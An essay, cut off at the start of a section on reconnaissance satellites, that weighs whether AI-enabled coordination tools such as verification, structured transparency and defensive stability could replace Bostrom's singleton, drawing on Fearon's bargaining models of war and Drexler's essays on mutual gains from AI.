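# Coordination technologies as alternatives to a single global decision-maker

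## The case for a single global decision-maker and what could replace it

Coordination technologies help independent actors find an agreement, check that everyone keeps it, or penalize those who break it. Examples include escrow accounts and satellites that count missile silos. These tools matter because no authority stands above states. A state that breaks an agreement has to fear only what the injured party can do in response, which may not be enough where weapons are concerned. One remedy is to create the missing authority, a single global decision-maker. The alternative is to give many independent actors tools good enough that they can manage without one, and some researchers think artificial intelligence could supply those tools.

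Both remedies address coordination problems, in which actors who choose separately produce a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. For example, two rivals might each spend a fifth of their income on weapons and end up no safer than if neither had.

### Bostrom's singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the single global decision-maker its usual name in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). In set theory, a singleton is a set with exactly one member. Bostrom uses the word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Its domain must include everything within reach, so a government of the entire Earth would not qualify if there were independent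 space colonies nearby.

A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. A superintelligent machine (an AI far more capable than any human) would be one if nobody else were strong enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. The concept is broader than world government or a dominant AI, since Bostrom also counts a world in which all advanced cultures share the same basic values and one in which everyone follows a single self-enforcing moral code.

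A moral code could produce a singleton without a ruler. Such a code might require its followers to give one another preferential treatment. While few people follow it, outsiders lose little. Once enough people have adopted it and can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, staying outside becomes a serious disadvantage, and the remaining outsiders join out of self-interest. If the code prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole world towards common goals, Bostrom calls the result a singleton. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent one might enforce only a few background conditions, so discreetly that its inhabitants would hardly notice it.

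What these arrangements have in common is the ability to solve global coordination problems. Bostrom lists four that he thinks especially important for the future of humanity:

- Arms races, which could end in enormous destruction or extinction, and which are costly even when no war follows.
- A race to colonise space, in which the competitors would burn up resources that nobody owns. The economist Robin Hanson built a model that predicts this outcome in the absence of a singleton.
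- Extreme inequality, if one state, group or individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or to seize vast resources.
- Harmful evolutionary paths, along which competition favours traits that lead somewhere dreadful. A singleton could change which traits succeed.

In his inequality case for a singleton, Bostrom argues that one created before anyone gained a decisive lead could share the benefits more fairly. He admits that whoever won such a lead might also become a singleton, so the argument supports only a singleton formed early and by agreement.

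He is frank about the costs. If a state goes bad, its people suffer; if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation does. A world of many states also has ways of limiting the damage that a world with one decision-maker would lack. A state that ruins its economy may fall behind its competitors, and other states may intervene. Some of its people can leave. Inventions made elsewhere seep in, and flourishing neighbours show would-be reformers what is possible. A bad singleton would have no neighbours. A good one might keep up a variety of internal societies as insurance, though that safeguard depends on its being good in the first place. There may be extra layers of bureaucracy to pay for as well, and any attempt to impose a singleton by force on powers able to resist could be very dangerous. (So, he adds, could some attempts to prevent one.)

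Bostrom suggests that a singleton, once formed, might be permanently stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it stop every internal challenge. He lists this only as a prediction, but it is also a disadvantage. It makes the main drawback of a singleton look worse, because a bad government that nobody can ever remove is a far greater disaster than one that lasts forty years.

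He still thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long growth in the scale of social organisation, from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. He expects better surveillance, lie detection and AI to help a singleton form, and cryptography to hinder at least the centralised kinds.

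The argument for a single global decision-maker depends on independent actors being unable to solve certain coordination problems. Bostrom writes that these problems "may be unsolvable" in a world with many independent agencies at the top. If they can be solved in such a world, most of the benefit of a single decision-maker disappears and the disadvantages remain. So it is worth knowing exactly why independent actors fail to coordinate.

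### Why rational states fight when a deal would suit both

A common explanation of war, given in roughly this form in Kenneth Waltz's influential *Man, the State, and War* (1959), is that states fight because nobody stops them. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that this doesn't explain why states fail to reach a settlement both would prefer. War is destructive, and both sides know this before they start. They would both do better to agree in advance on roughly the result they expect from fighting, and keep what the war would have destroyed. A theory of war between rational states has to explain what prevents such an agreement.

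In Fearon's model, states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*, and the war reduces A's payoff by *c*<sub>A</sub> and B's by *c*<sub>B</sub>. War is then worth *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to A and 1 − *p* − *c*<sub>B</sub> to B. Any peaceful division that gives A more than *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and less than *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is *c*<sub>A</sub> + *c*<sub>B</sub>, so it is never empty if war reduces either state's payoff.

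As an example, A and B both want a prize worth 100. A would win a war for it with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. War is therefore worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A and 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so both do better with any split that gives A between 50 and 70. A split of 60 to 40 gives each side its expected winnings without the losses from fighting.

The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and that the prize can be divided at any point. Fearon thinks these assumptions are mild, though he allows that Hitler may have been an exception to the second. To explain why wars still happen, he identifies two mechanisms that can keep rational states from settling within the range, and a possible third that he is lukewarm about.

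One is private information, together with a motive to lie about it. Suppose A does not know B's cost of war, which may be 10, as before, or 30, in which case war is worth only 10 to B. A can demand 70, which B will accept either way, or 90, which B will accept only if its cost is 30. If A thinks the higher cost is more likely than not, demanding 90 gives it more on average, so it will do so even though it risks war. Mistaken estimates of strength can also prevent a deal. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 while B puts its own at 0.7, A wants at least 50 and B at least 60, but there is only 100 to divide.

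Asking B would not help A, because B would claim to be fearless whatever the truth, and A knows it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning made little impression in Berlin, where the Secretary of State had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a state has to do something a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its troops, but such actions themselves carry a risk of war.

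Proving a claim can also hurt the side that proves it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's odds at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and a more accurate picture of their own army. The Russians would not have believed them if they had announced how good that army was, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning less likely. A tool that let one side prove a fact about itself without revealing the rest would have been very useful to both governments.

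The inability to commit supports the case for a singleton more than any other mechanism. Suppose both sides in the dispute over 100 know that A is growing stronger and will soon win a war with probability 0.8. War will then be worth 70 to A and only 10 to B, so A will be able to insist on a split of 90 to 10. Fighting now is worth 30 to B, and waiting may leave it with as little as 10. A would gladly promise B 35 permanently, because A would keep 65, while a war now is worth only 50 to it. But nothing will hold A to the promise once it is stronger, and B, knowing this, may fight now. This can happen without either side being misinformed or especially greedy. Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

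Could A pay in advance? Up to a point. Fearon extends the model to a prize that yields something in every period, with A's chance of victory rising from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub> after the first. Let *δ* be the weight B gives to the next period relative to the present one. B will attack, even if A surrenders the entire first period's prize, whenever

*δp*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − *δ*)².

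If A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the prize yields 100 each period, and fighting costs B 10 once, the condition holds when *δ* exceeds about 0.76. B is then patient enough that one period's gains won't keep it from attacking. A might do better by giving up some of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way: states that gained territory let their rivals gain some too, to weaken their motive for attacking.

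Surprise attack creates a similar problem. If A wins with probability 0.72 when it strikes first and 0.48 when B does, A needs at least 62 to refrain from attacking and B needs at least 42. These add up to 104, so again there is not enough to satisfy both. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first often causes wars on its own. Even in 1914, leaders who greatly overestimated this advantage did not reason from it until late in the crisis. More plausibly, it narrows the range of settlements both sides would accept, which leaves less room for other errors.

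He is lukewarm about one mechanism, indivisible stakes. If the prize is a throne, one side gets 100 and the other gets nothing, and either side would rather fight than get nothing. But states can usually add money or concessions on other matters, or draw lots, as Mafia families have reportedly done with construction contracts. A lottery that gave A the throne with probability 0.6 would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better than war for both. After the draw, however, the loser has nothing and could still gain by fighting. The political scientist Robert Powell concluded in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. Agreements that both sides prefer to war exist even when the stakes are indivisible, but the parties lack the means to bind themselves to them.

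Powell took the point further, arguing that better information does not always prevent war. After a few years of civil war, the fighters usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well, yet they keep fighting. In 1939, Britain became more willing to fight Hitler as it became more certain what kind of adversary he was. Powell traces preventive war, surprise attack and quarrels over strategic territory all to large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power. If he is right, tools that only make states better informed will leave some of the worst conflicts unresolved and may occasionally make war start sooner.

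Arms races fit the same framework, with the waste spread over years. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. They can agree to limit their military competition, but only to the extent that neither is then tempted into war. Fearon attributes the inefficiency to a feedback loop. When a state arms to deter the other, it values the status quo less, which makes it harder to deter. Powell notes that states may prefer to fight if deterring an attack forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. In the running example, if each side must spend 15 on deterrence, armed peace leaves 70 to share, while war leaves 80.

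Competition over advanced AI could combine several of these problems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead. If AI systems began to improve themselves quickly, one state might also gain a decisive advantage through the kind of large, rapid shift that worries Powell. Rendall and colleagues do not treat preventive war as the obvious outcome, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, it may be impossible to destroy a rival's programme, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and visible signs of a runaway lead could make a government willing to do so again.

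*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the leader in such a race could bind itself, using the United States as its case. If adversaries were very confident both that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it would use that advantage to trample them, a credible promise of restraint looks hard to make, though perhaps possible with great political effort and technical breakthroughs. If adversaries are unsure, which the paper describes as more realistic, partial reassurance may be enough to keep them from starting a war. This result is more hopeful than that of the bare model, but it depends on adversaries remaining unsure.

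### What a replacement would have to do

A singleton would deal with these failures by making the parties keep their bargains. Any replacement has to do the same work without an authority above the parties. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that nearly every attempt at cooperation starts with a bargaining problem, since there are many ways to write a treaty and the parties disagree about which is best. Monitoring and enforcement come next, since each party may gain by cheating once the deal is in force. A replacement therefore has to find the deal, verify that the parties are keeping it, and enforce it.

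Finding the deal means locating a point in the bargaining range even though both sides have reason to bluff, and arranging side payments where the stakes are hard to divide. Verification means checking whether a party is keeping the agreement, preferably without exposing secrets that would weaken that party. Enforcement is whatever stops or penalises a breach. In the example, A could not offer B enforcement. Both sides could see the deal clearly, and B would have learned only what it already expected from a perfect record of A's later conduct.

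Verification and enforcement are partly substitutes for each other, and the 1998 model gives the exchange rate. Suppose an agreement is worth *z* a year to a state, cheating is worth *a* a year until the other side detects it and responds, and the breakdown of cooperation afterwards costs *c* a year for ever. If *r* is the rate at which the state discounts the future and Δ the time it can cheat before the response comes, it will keep the agreement when

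*r*Δ ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*)/(*a* − *z*)].

Suppose cheating is worth 10, keeping the agreement 0.5, and a breakdown −0.5, with a discount rate of 5 per cent. Then the agreement holds only if the other side detects and responds to a breach within about two years. Faster detection can therefore make an agreement hold without a larger penalty. It can also get talks started, because, as Fearon points out, states have no reason to negotiate seriously over terms they could never monitor or enforce.

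Conditions that make agreements easier to enforce can also make them harder to reach. When states care more about the future, they have more to lose if cooperation ends, so they are less likely to break agreements. But the terms then matter for longer, so each side holds out for better ones. In the version of the model with two possible deals and full information, halving the discount rate doubles the expected delay before agreement. A tool that made treaties unbreakable might also cause a long delay before the first treaty is signed.

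The threat of later retaliation cannot deter a betrayal that leaves the victim unable to retaliate. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than face the other in a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim of the first betrayal is dead. The gunslingers need a sheriff, and a singleton is in effect a sheriff for the whole world. If a breach could give one party permanent dominance, a replacement for the singleton would have to prevent the breach or detect it while the others could still respond.

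AI might help with all of this. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced systems could reduce miscalculation, help monitor arms control agreements and let countries make binding commitments, which are close to the jobs listed above. They also warn that the same technology could spread deception and make the balance of power harder to judge.

### Three possible verdicts

Tools of this kind might remove the case for a singleton if independent actors could use them on the problems in Bostrom's list, including those where power shifts fast, for as long as the problems last. A singleton would then offer few added benefits to weigh against the danger of putting everything under one decision-maker.

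Coordination technologies might only postpone a single global decision-maker. An arrangement can work well for fifty years because a few governments hold all the dangerous weapons, or because no one can get far enough ahead to ignore retaliation. A technology that let anyone destroy a city would end the first condition, and a decisive lead in AI would end the second. Slow competition over centuries might wear down agreements that had survived both changes. Postponement would still be valuable, since people with more time can choose more carefully what kind of global decision-maker to build, if they must build one.

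Or coordination technologies might themselves amount to a singleton. Bostrom's moral code spreads only if its followers can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, which these technologies are meant to make possible. A web of agreements that watched everyone, penalised every breach and made it ruinous to stay outside could meet his definition even if nobody had intended to create a world government. Its builders would have avoided conquest and perhaps bureaucracy, but they would still face the question of what happens when the rules turn out to be bad and nobody can leave or change them.

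The two powers in the definition help to tell these outcomes apart. An arms treaty that any member can quit can neither suppress threats to its own supremacy nor control the major features of the world, so it would hardly count as a singleton, however well it worked. A system that no member could quit, and that governed weapons, trade and computing together, would be much harder to distinguish from one. The answer may also differ from problem to problem, since tools that settle an arms race between two governments might do nothing about a race to colonise space.

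## Drexler's proposal for mutual gains from AI

In Fearon's model, the range of settlements that two states prefer to war is as wide as the total value that fighting would destroy. Eric Drexler, the engineer who wrote *Nanosystems*, thinks advanced AI will widen this range enormously. Rivals who expect AI to make them all vastly richer would have far more to lose by fighting over shares, and AI could also help them build defences that threaten nobody. If he is right, great powers could end their arms races while staying independent.

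Drexler presented the idea in a 2018 talk in London at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Since 2024 he has developed it in a series of online essays, *AI Prospects*.

### A thousand times more to share

Drexler thinks of AI as a set of services that carry out tasks with limited time and resources, rather than as one machine pursuing its own aims. Research and development also consists of tasks, so AI can speed up the development of better AI and much else. He expects a huge increase in what he calls implementation capacity, the ability to design, produce and deploy complex systems quickly and on a large scale. In the 2018 talk he suggested that such a world could end poverty while leaving everyone's rank unchanged. Billionaires would build starships and the global poor would have only orbital spacecraft, a scenario he said he meant seriously.

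Drexler calls the futures worth aiming at "paretotopian". These are reachable futures in which almost everyone is better off than now and almost no one is worse off. An ordinary Pareto improvement also leaves no one worse off, but it needs to benefit only one party, and the gain may be tiny.

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2024) illustrates the effect of abundance with two actors who each start with 50 of 100 units of resources. If the total stays fixed, one can gain only what the other loses. If it grows to 150, both can gain, but an actor that takes 90 per cent leaves the other with 15, down from 50. If it grows to 100,000, even an actor that gets a tenth has 10,000, 200 times its original holding. Drexler concludes that securing a substantial share of the expansion then matters much more than securing a bigger share than the other side.

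Ordinary growth is too slow to have this effect. At 3.5 per cent a year, Drexler's figure for the world economy, a thousandfold increase takes about 200 years, so a government deciding whether to fight this decade can treat the economy's size as nearly fixed. He thinks AI could make the whole expansion happen within the period decision-makers plan for. But they would have to believe this beforehand, and they may reasonably hesitate. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) questions forecasts that leap in a few years from automated AI research to vast engineering projects in space, and recommends thinking harder about what it would take to build them.

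### When a grab for more would pay

Drexler assumes that the value of resources rises with their logarithm, so every doubling adds the same value. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts for as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. Using a logarithm is a common way to represent the fact that extra money matters less to the rich.

Suppose a state can accept an even split or try to take 90 per cent, at the risk of ending up with 10. With fixed resources and a chance of success *s*, the attempt pays if

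*s* ln 90 + (1 − *s*) ln 10 > ln 50,

which means that *s* must exceed ln 5 / ln 9, or about 73 per cent. Now multiply everything by a thousand. The state compares 50,000 with a gamble between 90,000 and 10,000, the ratios are the same as before, and it still needs a 73 per cent chance. Under logarithmic utility, growth alone does nothing to discourage greed.

The result changes if a failed attempt wrecks the expansion and returns the state to its original 50. The state then needs a success chance of ln 1,000 / ln 1,800, or about 92 per cent. The table gives the chance needed for expansions of different sizes.

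| Total after expansion | Chance needed if failure leaves 10 per cent of the new total | Chance needed if failure leaves the original 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (no expansion) | 73% | 0% |
| 150 | 73% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 80% |
| 100,000 | 73% | 92% |

So the argument depends on conflict destroying the gains. It doesn't need the full thousandfold increase, since a tenfold one already has much of the effect. Drexler does account for the danger of conflict. He said in 2018 that "greed brings risk", and his essay mentions global destruction as a possible result. If a failed grab left the state with a hundredth of what it has today, the state would need a 95 per cent chance of success to justify the attempt.

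However, a grab may not lead to destruction. An actor that receives only 10,000 out of 100,000 is still far better off than before, and by resisting it might lose everything. If it cares only about resources, it should give in. The greedy side can work this out too, and then its risk is much lower than the 92 per cent figure implies. A wider bargaining range contains more lopsided deals as well as more fair ones. Real states do not always give in, though, and this might deter the greedy side. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* similarly describes how a bid for decisive advantage can look profitable in isolation but lose on average once rivals react.

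Drexler replies to the arithmetic in a footnote. He admits that the logarithm treats the two doublings above as equal, but says most people earning $100,000 a year would be far more eager to double their present income than to double a windfall of $100 million. How much a difference matters depends on the position from which it is judged, and from today's position the gap between 50,000 and 90,000 looks small.

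This is psychologically plausible and helps Drexler's case somewhat. If value flattens out faster than a logarithm at great wealth, a loss from 50,000 to 10,000 outweighs a gain from 50,000 to 90,000 by more than it would with logarithmic value. With value proportional to −1/*x*, for example, the state needs a 90 per cent chance of success even when the expansion survives. But the flattening makes the loss matter less as well as the gain. Someone who hardly cares whether a windfall is $100 million or $200 million may hardly care whether it is $100 million or $20 million, and if nobody cares much about shares, other motives will decide whether they fight.

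The footnote also makes the argument depend on a single large decision. A thousandfold expansion is roughly 17 increases of 50 per cent. If governments take these one at a time, and a failed grab loses only the latest increase, each decision resembles the second row of the table, where a 41 per cent chance of success is enough. Drexler himself says that a series of small decisions is not equivalent to one big one.

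Status is another motive, since only one country can be the richest, however rich they all become. Drexler replies that abundance softens this to some degree, because large differences in wealth can coexist with a high standard of living for everyone. He has less to offer against the desire for power over other people, since a larger economy doesn't give a ruler a neighbour's obedience. He calls this desire "problematic" and connects it with the wider question of security among unequals.

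### How much detection cooperation needs

Even a division that both sides prefer to war can fail if either can gain by cheating on it. *Coercive Cooperation* (Drexler, 2025) presents the choice facing two great powers as a payoff matrix. Each can either cooperate, by seeking security through defence, or seek domination through offensive superiority. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
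|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **A seeks domination** | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

The last cell represents an arms race that either side might win or lose. Drexler writes that informed, rational states with confidence in each other would choose to cooperate. But by his numbers, a state that chose once and could not check on the other would do better to seek domination. Doing so brings 100 instead of 95 if the other side cooperates, and an average of 0 instead of −100 if the other side also seeks domination, assuming victory and defeat are equally likely.

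Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts it with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, and one who runs off gets only a rabbit. Confidence in the others is enough to solve the stag hunt, because every hunter prefers the stag. It isn't enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because a state in Drexler's matrix that is certain of its rival's good faith gains 5 by betraying it.

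However, even a small chance of detection can cancel this five-point gain. Suppose the victim notices the cheating in time with probability *p*, and both sides then return to the open contest, worth 0 on average. Cheating is then worth 100(1 − *p*) and cooperating is worth 95, so cooperation is the better choice once *p* exceeds 5 per cent. If cooperation is worth only 60, perhaps because there is less abundance than expected, the threshold is 40 per cent. Drexler concedes in a footnote that his small gap reflects material welfare and may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary". If those joys made victory worth 200, and so raised the average value of an open contest to 50, the threshold would be 70 per cent with cooperation still worth 95.

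Fear of catastrophe discourages states from defecting from an AI agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) addresses the objection that states will abandon any such agreement to get ahead. It argues that verification lowers the expected value of defecting by making it harder for a defector to build a large lead, and that an agreement is more stable the more it reduces the risk of catastrophe. In the matrix, if a renewed race is worth −50 instead of 0, a 3.3 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter defection.

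No sensible government would accept these odds, because they deter cheating only by a rival that has exactly these payoffs and acts on expected value. A government also has to consider that the rival might cheat anyway, either through miscalculation or because it values victory more than the matrix assumes. If the chance of that is one half, cooperating is worth 0.5 with detection at 6 per cent, hardly better than an open arms race, and 42.5 with detection at 90 per cent. The 90 per cent rate would also have to hold against determined opponents. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars on evading verification.

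### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

If Japan had explained to Russia in 1904 why it expected to do well in a war, its plans would have been less likely to work. Structured transparency is meant to address problems of this kind by arranging the flow of information so that a checker learns the agreed facts and nothing else. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, whose handler finds out whether a bag is safe without learning what else is in it.

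Trask and colleagues divide the problem into five parts, which they illustrate with a letter. The envelope stops the postal service from reading it (input privacy). The writer leaves out anything that would let the recipient work out personal details (output privacy). A signature identifies the sender (input verification), and a wax seal shows that nobody has tampered with the contents (output verification). Sending the letter in a safe that only the recipient can open ensures that the right people control it (flow governance).

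An arms inspection could use all five. Suppose two states have agreed to keep no more than 1,000 missiles each. Sensors in each state's factories and depots send signed records to a sealed computer, whose program both sides have examined and neither can change alone. The computer reports only whether either state's total exceeds 1,000. Inspectors never see the records, and they can't ask about one depot at a time, because enough of those answers would show them where to aim an attack.

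Trask and colleagues describe three problems with older methods. Anyone who receives information can copy it and use it for something else. Sharing one fact can also reveal others, as when a driving licence proves that its holder is old enough to enter a bar but also shows the holder's other details. A trusted inspector could see everything and report only the relevant fact, but someone would then have to monitor the inspector. Modern cryptography helps most with the second and third problems. Some techniques let several parties compute a result together while each keeps its own data secret, though they can require heavy computation or a lot of communication. Trask and colleagues don't think the copying problem can ever be fully solved.

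Drexler (2024), in *Security without Dystopia*, adds practical controls such as a fixed number of questions, access that expires, and permissions that several parties must grant together and can later withdraw. An AI system could search everything inside a sealed facility and report only specified threats. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union already did something similar with limited inspections and missile silos left open to satellites. He acknowledges that large systems like this would be complex, could fail in many ways and would have to earn their users' trust.

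Inspectors cannot use cryptography to check a factory that nobody has declared. It is also unclear what they should measure when a weapon depends on AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently, while no comparable method can detect harmful behaviour by an AI system before it happens. Inspectors can confirm that an interceptor carries fuel for 20 kilometres, but they would find it much harder to confirm that its software will never direct it at a city or that nobody will later replace the software.

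More transparency can also increase the danger. In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* (2025), Drexler argues that nobody can be confident of winning an AI race, since progress is erratic and governments don't know what their rivals have built or stolen. He regards this uncertainty as useful because it makes gambling on victory unattractive. An inspection that revealed which side was about to win could remove that restraint and give the loser a reason to attack, much as Powell's account of shifting power would predict. Drexler therefore wants arrangements that deliberately keep some information hidden.

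### Defences that threaten nobody

While detection makes cheating riskier, good defences would make it less profitable. If they held the gain from a betrayal down to 90, a state that expected its rival to cooperate would do better by cooperating too, even without inspections, and the matrix would become a stag hunt. Victims of betrayal would also lose less than 100. Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited drives states into competition more strongly than anything else, and a state that can survive a rival's first move can wait to see what that move is.

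Normally, when one state tries to protect itself, it makes others less safe. This is called the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. Jervis argues that how severe the dilemma is depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether others can tell an offensive force from a defensive one. Combining these two factors gives four possible worlds.

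| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous | A security dilemma, but states may find compatible policies |
| **Forces look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

Drexler thinks AI can move the world from the first cell to the last. In what he calls defensive stability, each power would have defences strong enough to make attack pointless, and each could verify that the others' defences could not be used for conquest. Peaceful states could then recognise one another by what they built. An aggressor would have to start building something else, which would warn everyone.

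The same weapon can serve both attack and defence. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that whether a weapon is offensive or defensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at". Jervis gives the example of Egypt, which could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without its air defences. Even forts can help an aggressor, by guarding one border while its army crosses another. Jervis still thinks some defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. A fort can't occupy foreign territory, and a state that relied almost entirely on fortifications and immovable artillery would hardly threaten its neighbours. By this standard, AI-built defences would be most reassuring if physical limits kept them within the state's own territory.

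Nuclear weapons reverse the usual distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. Two states that can destroy each other's cities deter each other because neither can protect its people. A state that builds a working shield escapes retaliation and can make demands, so under nuclear deterrence a missile defence counts as an offensive weapon. Jervis cites this as one reason for the treaty restricting such systems. Drexler's defences are meant to neutralise existing offensive weapons, presumably including nuclear missiles. If one power finished its shield a year before its rival, the rival would have good reason to panic during that year. Drexler therefore insists on coordinated deployment.

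Drexler argues in *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) that defence can be made dominant if defenders deploy on a much larger scale than attackers, and that people wrongly assume the scales will be similar. If it takes ten interceptors to stop one missile, missiles have the advantage at equal numbers, but a state with 100,000 interceptors has little to fear from a neighbour with 1,000 missiles. Enough AI-driven production would make such huge imbalances possible, and verification can stop anyone from building the missiles to match.

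The success of the defence therefore depends on the agreement. Whoever can make 100,000 interceptors in a few months could presumably make tens of thousands of missiles just as quickly. Jervis expected warning because offensive forces almost always take considerable time to build and are hard to hide, but very fast production would shorten that time. The agreement would then hold only while inspectors could detect a breakout before the cheat completed it, which is a more demanding form of Fearon's condition about the speed of response.

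Unequal resources make this harder. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of the series, Drexler says that abundance addresses motivation but not security. He claims that one actor's great wealth need not endanger another if the defences are sound, but he leaves the detailed argument for later. Logarithmic utility may suit a family's income, but it is a poor model for military power, because a state with 90,000 units of resources can outbuild a state with 10,000 by nine to one, just as it could with 90 against 10. A poorer state that fears being outbuilt has a reason to fight over shares however rich it becomes. Jervis adds that a state that is safe because it is much stronger than its neighbours can use that safety to exploit them.

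### Pressing a rival to accept mutual security

Drexler expects that one government may come to believe in defensive stability while its rival does not, because military institutions have organised themselves around winning, many officials have never considered the alternative, and each side suspects that the other will exploit any concession. For this situation he proposes coercive cooperation, which means using pressure to move an adversary towards an arrangement that benefits both sides. The pressure is supposed to help the other government overcome its own ignorance and inertia, rather than extract concessions as ordinary coercion does. Some of that government's analysts may already be arguing for the same arrangement.

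Drexler prefers warnings to threats, following a distinction made by the economist Thomas Schelling. "If you attack our homeland, we'll defend ourselves" is a warning, and others believe it because the speaker would want to defend itself if attacked. A promise to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on an ally is a threat, and an enemy may not believe it because carrying it out might be disastrous for the country that made it. On this view, a government can warn its rival that an unlimited AI arms race may destroy them both without threatening to punish anyone.

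In practice the distinction is less clear, because the government issuing the warning is also one of the racers and could reduce the danger by slowing down. Drexler adds that if the rival understands the offer and still refuses, this suggests hostile intent, and stepping up one's own military preparations is then a natural response. But a rival might refuse because it doubts the inspections or thinks its share unsafe. Jervis warns that states are especially likely to misjudge hostility because they underestimate how threatening they look to others. Drexler says the rival should be free to apply the same pressure in return, but two governments doing this at once would be hard to tell apart from ordinary enemies unless they were unusually patient.

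### Getting there

Drexler doesn't expect or ask governments to change course soon. In his "late pivot" scenario, they go on competing while analysts on both sides study AI-enabled defences, hold informal talks and draw up contingency plans. As the dangers grow, the old consensus breaks down and leaders adopt the plans. Arms industries use their skills and factories from the race to build defences, so the companies and military staffs involved keep their work. The change might take years, or only months if AI speeds it up enough.

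Drexler's forecast of the order in which the tools will arrive implies a timing problem. He expects provably secure software first, then structured transparency, which depends on trustworthy software. Enormous productive capacity follows, along with the ability to deploy new kinds of systems at scale. Verifiably defensive systems in overwhelming numbers come last, because they depend on all the rest. For some time, then, states would be able to build new offensive weapons very quickly but would not yet have the defences meant to make those weapons useless.

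This is when Fearon's commitment problem would be at its worst. Drexler recognises that a nuclear power that thinks it is losing the race might explode a weapon at high altitude off its rival's coast, hoping to destroy data centres far inland without directly killing anyone, and gamble that the rival would not escalate. He answers that transparency comes early in the sequence, so rivals can begin building confidence before the most dangerous capabilities appear, and can take small steps that leave neither exposed. That seems the best available answer, but it requires governments to start using the early tools while they still hope to win. The late pivot would have to survive both the uncertain period before AI reaches human-level generality and the race itself, and *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, debates which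 of the two carries the greatest risks.

*How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to the essays, compares his approach to judo because he tries to set things up so that powerful actors will push towards good outcomes for their own reasons. The guide also lists questions on which he has said little, including how such a world could go badly wrong and what concrete steps would lead towards it. His own example of preventing engineered pandemics shows one way it could go wrong. He suggests that AI could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and intervene before anyone made a dangerous organism. He admits that this level of control raises dystopian prospects, and whoever directed it would have much of the power that Bostrom attributes to a singleton.

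By mid-2026 no pivot was in sight. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, described the AI race between the two superpowers as barely controlled and saw little sign of an arms control agreement. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called defence against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but warned against using it as an excuse for recklessness. A rival government would still have to judge from the outside whether the new models were meant for defence.

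## Reconnaissance satellites and nuclear arms treaties

For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had to judge each other's weapons from the outside. Satellites made this far easier, and from 1972 the two governments signed treaties that relied on them for verification. The treaties limited parts of the arms race for decades but did not stop it, and Bostrom treats the arms race as a failure of coordination. Their record is evidence of what verification can achieve when no higher authority can enforce an agreement.

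### Counting missiles from orbit

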